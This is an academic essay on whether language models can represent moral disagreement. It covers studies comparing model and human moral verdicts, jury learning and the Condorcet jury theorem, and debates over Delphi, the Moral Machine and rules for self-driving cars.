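*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether language models reproduce moral disagreement. The researchers used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Yudkin and colleagues studied, and kept replies that judged whether the writer was in the wrong, along with their reasons. Language models are trained on Reddit and might have memorised the verdicts, so the researchers had a program retell each post as a neutral story. They kept only the 7.2 per cent of stories that the program never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 per dilemma.

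The researchers prompted each model as many times as there were human judgements of a dilemma, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts among the model's answers with the share among people's. If 55 per cent of people and 90 per cent of the model's answers accept an act, the gap is 35 percentage points. The average gap was 23 to 25 points for OpenAI's models and 29 to 33 for Anthropic's. It was slightly smaller, at 22 points, for a panel that pooled ten models' answers.

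The models did well where people agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for OpenAI's models, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

A program that predicted an even split for every dilemma, without reading it, would never be off by more than 10 points where 50 to 60 per cent of people agree. The dilemmas are spread about equally over five levels of agreement, from 50–60 per cent up to 90–100 per cent, so the program's average gap over all of them would be about 25 points. The OpenAI models did hardly any better than that, although they were much more accurate on the clear cases.

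Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used Kaleido, the model that generates free-text names for values, to extract 3,783 value expressions from those reasons. Many were near-duplicates, such as "emotional well-being of Michael". A program grouped them into 73 clusters, which five people revised into a list of 60 values.

People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of all mentions by models and only 35.2 per cent of mentions by people. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values that models neglected most. Part of the difference may be stylistic, since 32 different people wrote the 32 human replies while each model wrote all of its own answers, but a model meant to represent a group still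 needs to reflect the group's variety.

Models can also reach the same moral verdicts as people but give different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that the strongest models agreed closely with majority verdicts but cited different grounds than people did.

To close the gap, Russo and colleagues estimated how often people mention each of the 60 values for each topic, such as family or work. Before each answer, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 to 8 points, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. Always predicting an even split would do at least as well on the most divided dilemmas, but its average gap across all dilemmas would be 25 points, so the values do carry information about particular cases. But they estimated the proportions from the same collection of replies they used for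 the test, so the method may do worse on new dilemmas.

Repeating the procedure with six moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement. This is some of the best evidence that a short list of moral dimensions is too coarse to predict how people divide over a case.

### Value priorities in clinical decisions

The reasons given in writing for a decision may not be the ones that drove it. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, therefore infer values from choices. Their tool, ValuePrism, is separate from the earlier dataset of that name. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas and had physicians check them. Each dilemma has two reasonable options and involves at least two of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing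 individual and public good).

Each option gets +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's scores from the first's gives a difference d for each value. The researchers then fit weights to a decision-maker's choices:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄,

where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This is the weighted sum and logistic function of Kim and colleagues again. Take the choice between holding a psychiatric patient against their will and letting them go, with invented numbers. If holding the patient scores −2 on autonomy, +1 on beneficence, +2 on nonmaleficence and −1 on justice, and the weights are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the total is −0.5 and the chance of holding the patient is 38 per cent. A last step turns the four weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

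Twenty-five physicians in the United States judged each case once, and 12 language models judged each case ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models, which included GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. Their recommendations varied no more on the cases that divided physicians than on the others. Their written advice mentioned 86 per cent of the relevant values, in an average that weighted both sides equally. The models' written advice was therefore close to Overton pluralism, but their recommendations were far from distributional pluralism.

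Consistency isn't a fault in itself. A physician who judged the same case ten times might give the same answer each time, as most of Boerstler and colleagues' participants usually did with kidney patients. But a popular model could give the same advice to millions of people, while a doctor with strong opinions advises a limited number of patients.

Autonomy had a share of 43.7 per cent in the physicians' pooled choices, but only 6.1 to 12.8 per cent in the choices of four models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4. The other eight models were within the range of individual physicians. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but this variation helps a patient only if they consult more than one model.

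The percentages make these profiles look more precise than they are. When other physicians rescored the options, mostly the same models were closest to the physician panel and furthest from it, but only two of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four values. The finding that some models give autonomy unusually little weight is more reliable than any one model's exact order of values.

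### Jury learning

A distributional model needs a population to match, and the data often settle which one by accident. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, turn this into an explicit choice. They worked with 107,620 social media comments, which a pool of 17,280 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. Their method has four steps:

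1. Train a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's groups (such as gender, race and politics) and that person's own past ratings.
2. Let the user fill 12 jury seats, for example with six women and six men. The seats can depend on the case, so that a comment about women gets more female jurors.
3. Draw people who fit the seats, predict their ratings and take the average. Repeat this with 100 different juries.
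4. Return the median of the 100 averages, and show how much the juries differed.

How jury seats are divided between groups can decide the verdict. In the divided town, a jury of six younger and six older people would on average approve of Sam's lie by 55 per cent to 45. With the same opinions but three younger and nine older people, approval would be (3 × 90 + 9 × 20) / 12 = 37.5 per cent, and the verdict would be "wrong".

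Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data and changed 13.6 per cent of a standard classifier's decisions, mainly on comments that people already disagreed about. Some of the change may be due to better predictions rather than different jurors, because Gordon and colleagues did not compare these juries with one that had the original make-up.

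Sorensen and colleagues later generalised the idea into a type of test for language models. The test scores an answer separately for each juror, then combines the scores using an explicit rule. Suppose three jurors give answer X scores of 9, 9 and 1, and answer Y scores of 6, 6 and 5. X has the higher average, but Y wins if the rule counts only the lowest score. A single parameter can shift the rule gradually between averaging the scores and counting only the lowest.

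Chandak and colleagues discuss juries of different language models and warn that choosing the models is a value judgement. The early evidence for such juries is weak. Russo and colleagues' panel of ten models came only one point closer to people's judgements than its best member did, so a varied panel of models is a poor substitute for a varied group of people.

### Prejudice, stereotypes and the need to act

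A model that matches a population's moral judgements also reproduces its prejudices. If one person in five would rank a patient lower because of ethnicity, a distributional model gives that answer one time in five. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, but then somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the output no longer matches the population.

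This reply works if the modeller separates describing opinion from deciding how to act, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend. A model of public opinion should then include the prejudice, but a program that ranks patients should not. Juries need the same care, because a model built on the judgements of racist jurors will reproduce their racism. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish who sits on their juries so that the people affected can object. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and argues that whose interests count is a question of governance, which technical design alone cannot settle.

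Another objection is that groups are not uniform, so a model told to answer "as a conservative" may produce a stereotype. Gordon and colleagues' results support this. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.90 on average. Adding raters' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual histories reduced it to 0.61, so group membership supplied less than a third of the improvement. In Russo and colleagues' study, giving OpenAI's models prompts that described forum users' age and gender worked no better than giving them plain prompts.

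Modelling individuals is the natural way to represent disagreement, but it needs data from enough people in each group. Gordon and colleagues' test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, which would reveal whether a model predicts differences that don't exist.

The hardest objection to answer is that a machine often has to pick one option. A hospital can't divide a kidney between patients in proportion to the support for each. Choosing at random, with probabilities that match the level of support, would respect those proportions, but Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is unsuitable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. Any other rule means aggregating the judgements, with the same risks for minorities as averaging weights.

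Knowing how people split on a moral question can change what the machine does. A hospital program could act by itself when 95 per cent of people would agree with the decision and refer a 55–45 case to a committee, noting which groups object and why. The committee might also want to know whether the people surveyed firmly disagreed with one another or were each torn between options they could not rank. For a self-driving car, the split is useful earlier, to the people who write its rules.

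## Whether a model of collective judgement has moral authority

The people who write a self-driving car's rules may learn that most respondents would save a young person before an old one. Whether they should program the car to do so depends on whether the finding has *moral authority*, meaning that it is itself a reason to act that way.

### The case for following the model

Defenders of these models have put forward the parts of an argument for their authority, which fit together like this:

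1. There is no agreed moral theory that a programmer could write into a machine.
2. Machines have to act anyway.
3. People's moral judgements are the best available evidence of what is right.
4. Combining many judgements cancels out individual errors.
5. So a machine should act on the combined judgement of many people.

Noothigattu and colleagues consider the lack of an agreed ethical theory the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Utilitarians would divert it, while some philosophers who put duties before outcomes would not. A strict egalitarian should toss a coin, so that all six people have the same chance of survival.

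In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) question whether machines need to make moral decisions at all. A seat belt prevents injuries without any model of ethics, and they would prefer machine learning to play a similarly modest role by assisting people's decisions. This is good advice for many uses, but it does not settle what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The manufacturer has to program some response, and even programming the car to always stay on course is a moral choice.

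The claim about evidence has some plausibility, because moral theories also rely on intuitions about cases. Savulescu and colleagues point out that a programmer who ignored the public would rely on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives may be unusual and whose answers also change with the wording of a question. They think a widely shared intuition supports a moral view unless the intuition turns out to come from prejudice.

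In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) argue that a machine trained on human judgements might be morally better than any individual human, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" are "washed out in the aggregate". They were replying to critics who had suggested that such a machine could never be morally better than humans.

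### When errors cancel and when they don't

The *Condorcet jury theorem* concerns an odd number of people, at least three, voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. It assumes that each person has the same chance, p, of being right and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

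Suppose that p is 0.6. A majority of three people is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

With 101 people, the chance rises to 98 per cent. But if p is 0.4, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right, and a majority of 101 people is right only 2 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that people share some of their errors. Each person has a 70 per cent chance of being right in 80 per cent of cases, but only a 20 per cent chance in the other 20 per cent, where a common prejudice affects everyone. An individual is still right 60 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

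| Number of people | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,000,001 | Almost 100% | 80% |

When voters share errors, the majority is right in at most 80 per cent of cases, however many people vote. In the cases affected by prejudice, one person is right one time in five, but a majority of 101 people is almost never right. A survey of millions therefore does not protect against a prejudice that most of its respondents share. Savulescu and colleagues note that beliefs in the inferiority of women and the superiority of white people were once very widely held.

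The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Talat and colleagues compare moral surveys with a famous contest to guess an ox's weight. The average guess was very close, and weighing the ox could confirm it. They call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because no measurement can verify a moral answer. Moral questions may still have right answers, and Talat and colleagues consider discrimination against Roma people wrong even where most people accept it. But without a way to verify the answers, it is hard to establish that people are right more than half the time, as the argument from error cancellation requires.

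### From opinion to reason

Even if most people are right about a case, their opinion does not make the act right. A patient who asks why someone else got the kidney learns nothing about that person's need or prospects from the answer "most people would have chosen her." *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) objects to inferring what a machine ought to do from what people say they would do. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the creators of the Moral Machine, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. But Awad later co-wrote the paper in which Noothigattu and colleagues use the data to automate decisions.

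A defender can try to justify the inference in two ways. One treats people's judgements as evidence of what is right, in which case shared errors are a serious problem. The other appeals to legitimacy, on the grounds that people have a claim to influence the rules they live under even when they are mistaken. Savulescu and colleagues accept both, and think that in a democracy a policy's agreement with public preferences counts in its favour, though other reasons may outweigh it.

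Legitimacy requires a process that people can take part in and challenge, but it does not require accurate judgements. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, were not voting on a traffic law. Talat and colleagues describe turning existing judgements into norms as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without giving anyone a chance to debate the result.

Predicting judgements and making good ones can also require different behaviour from a model. Conitzer and colleagues note that people answer the same dilemma differently when its wording or its place in a series changes. A model that predicts people's answers has to reproduce these effects, while one that makes coherent judgements should avoid them. Beyond some point, a model can predict answers more accurately only by copying more of people's mistakes.

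### Who answered, and how

In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne (2020) rejects both the approach behind the Moral Machine and its use for deciding what machines should do. Rigley (2022) summarises several of Etienne's objections. The respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy, and nobody can tell whether their votes reflect what they think is most ethical. They also gave first reactions instead of reasoning about what was right. Etienne concludes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

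This is too strong as a general claim, because by the jury theorem even poorly informed people can be very reliable as a group if their errors are independent. But people's first reactions to the same set of pictures probably share many errors.

As a partial reply, the Moral Machine's creators argue that a driver in a real crash acts on reflex, whereas a manufacturer can program a car in advance to do what people consider best when they are not under pressure. This answers the complaint that people might behave differently on the road. However, the lack of pressure is an advantage only if people use it to think, and the site did not require them to.

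Its creators do not want to settle the rules by referendum either. They would leave regulation to policy experts, who could use public preferences to break a tie or prepare for objections to an unpopular rule. That is a reasonable defence of collecting the data, but it gives the results far less authority than they have in the voting system that some of the creators helped design.

Respondents also bore no responsibility for what followed. Talat and colleagues make this point about Delphi, the language model trained on crowdworkers' judgements. Someone can ask a crowdworker to defend a judgement, but Delphi recombines many people's answers into verdicts on cases that none of them considered. Etienne likewise argues that the chain of moral responsibility breaks down when a machine decides. The law could still hold a manufacturer liable, as it does for faulty brakes. But anyone who wants to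 challenge a particular verdict needs the reasons for it, and it is harder to find someone who can give them.

Researchers can correct an unrepresentative sample more easily than the other faults. Savulescu and colleagues are fairly confident in the Moral Machine data because no demographic characteristic reversed a preference. Delphi's training data came mostly from white American crowdworkers, so a broader sample would help. But it would not remove prejudices that are common in the whole population. Talat and colleagues point out that in parts of Europe, a representative sample would include a majority with anti-Roma views.

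### Delphi's critics and its authors

Talat and colleagues' deeper objection to averaging is that societies change their moral views through disagreement. Opponents of slavery began as dissenters. A model trained on the judgements of their time would have treated their answers as deviations from the norm and could not have taken into account that their arguments were better.

They also reject the description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, because it returns a moral judgement ("it's wrong") rather than a prediction about people ("most of the crowdworkers would call this wrong"). They are right about the wording, and it matters to a user who takes the answer as advice. But a developer could change the output to a prediction without changing the model, so this objection applies more to how people present and use Delphi than to what it has learned.

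Some of Delphi's answers are not clearly moral judgements. For example, it answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of social judgements, citing psychologists who see no coherent boundary between moral and conventional norms. That breadth is defensible in a study of how people judge, but the difference between a rude act and a seriously wrong one matters more when a machine acts on the results.

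Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the crowdworkers' judgements are correct. They chose to learn from examples partly to limit the influence of their own values, since researchers who write rules must first decide which principles to consider. They acknowledge that a model trained this way can learn prejudices that crowdworkers share, and they draw their remedy from the American philosopher John Rawls.

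### Correcting judgements with principles

In 1951 Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". It starts from the judgements competent people make about a variety of cases and looks for principles that would lead to the same judgements. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a large-scale version of this idea, with crowdworkers supplying the judgements and a neural network finding the patterns.

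The resemblance is only partial. Savulescu and colleagues explain that Rawls wanted considered judgements from people who are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their prejudices. Few people who answer an online survey meet this standard. Also, nobody can read and discuss a network's parameters as they could a set of principles.

Rawls later developed the method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person revises their judgements and principles in light of each other until the two agree. Suppose someone thinks that a car should save five people rather than one, and a woman rather than a man. They also accept the principle that everyone has equal standing. Favouring the woman conflicts with this principle, so they give up that judgement. But if equal standing means giving everyone the same chance of survival, the car should toss a coin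 between the five and the one. They find this unacceptable, so they revise the principle to say that each life counts equally, which allows the car to save the larger group.

A predictive model supplies the judgements about cases, or at least raw material for them. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi provides only this bottom-up half and needs principles to constrain it. Training cannot supply those principles, because it rewards a model for matching people's judgements, including those a good principle would reject. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a model may depart from some of its training answers. But it does so when other answers outweigh them, so a prejudice that runs through most of the data will survive.

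Savulescu and colleagues adapt reflective equilibrium to public policy. First they screen the survey data, removing answers that depend on wording or passing mood and checking that the sample is representative. Then policymakers, with help from citizens and experts, compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory it fits, and loses its influence if it conflicts with most reasonable theories. Savulescu and colleagues offer no ready procedure for cases where the theories are divided.

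### Should a car favour the young?

The choice between younger and older victims is such a case. A commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published its rules for self-driving cars in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). When an accident is unavoidable, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. In the Moral Machine, respondents spared the young about three times in four.

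The commission can argue that people have equal dignity whatever their age. Savulescu and colleagues connect its rule with Kantian ethics, on which nobody's rights may be sacrificed for other people's benefit. The commission can also point out that the same respondents favoured fit people and people of high status. If those preferences should not guide a car, the preference for the young should not guide one merely because it is stronger. Etienne regards age, gender and status as morally irrelevant. The public may agree with the commission, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat people equally regardless of age when they had that option.

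The other side can reply that age differs from status and gender because it affects how much a person stands to lose. If a car chooses at random between a child with 70 years ahead and an adult with ten, it saves 40 years of life on average, compared with 70 if it always saves the child. Utilitarians would therefore normally save the younger person. Rawls's own theory relies on what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, and Savulescu and colleagues think it plausible that they would also favour the young, who have had less life so far. They caution that people's actual answers to such questions are more complicated. Health services already give some priority to younger patients, and respondents using the Moral Machine's sliders, which allowed equal treatment, still showed a preference for the young.

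Comparing public preferences with moral theories makes some progress. None of the three theories that Savulescu and colleagues consider supports saving women before men, so the preference for saving women should have no influence. On age, the Kantian view opposes the public preference, while the other two tend to support it. Surveying more people would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether years of life should count in such a choice, and a survey can only measure how many people think they should.

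### A shared threshold with local weights

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes combining principles with local opinion. A universal threshold excludes arguments that no community may use, and the system weighs the remaining considerations as the local community does. The proposal is a design, with no working system to test.

A language model would learn the threshold from philosophical writing on ethics and from cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible result. For example, maximising total welfare might justify killing one person to give their organs to five others. The local weights would come from patterns in a community's moral choices. Yaacov's system would let a country favour merit over equality, or privacy over security, but would not let it discriminate against a religious minority. For decisions that leave no time to deliberate, the system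 would train a faster model to imitate its conclusions.

The threshold addresses shared errors, because a prejudice below it gets no weight however many people hold it. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, it would presumably exclude the preference for executives over homeless people.

Age is more difficult. Suppose a car can save either one child or two elderly people, each life has a weight of 1.0, and the local community adds 1.2 for a child. The child then scores 2.2 and the two elderly people 2.0, so the car saves the child. If the threshold excludes age, the scores are 1.0 and 2.0, and the car saves the elderly people. The outcome depends on whether "she is younger" is an admissible argument, which the proposal does not settle. The philosophical writing that the system would learn from contains support for both the argument and the principle that forbids it.

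Yaacov's examples show that the threshold cannot be neutral between moral theories. It excludes refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, although Yaacov acknowledges that deontology may support the refusal. Someone therefore has to decide which conclusions the threshold should exclude. Yaacov also leaves open whether experts or ordinary people should provide the judgements for the local weights. In the published version of their paper on benchmarking, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that researchers should state whose values they are using.

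If age is admissible, Germany could still give it a weight of zero as a local priority. A car might then save the child in Strasbourg and, minutes later, the two elderly people in Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine. Yaacov accepts that similar cases may have different outcomes in different cultures. But if the German rule rests on human dignity, it applies to people in Strasbourg too, and the preferences of French respondents are no reason to set it aside.
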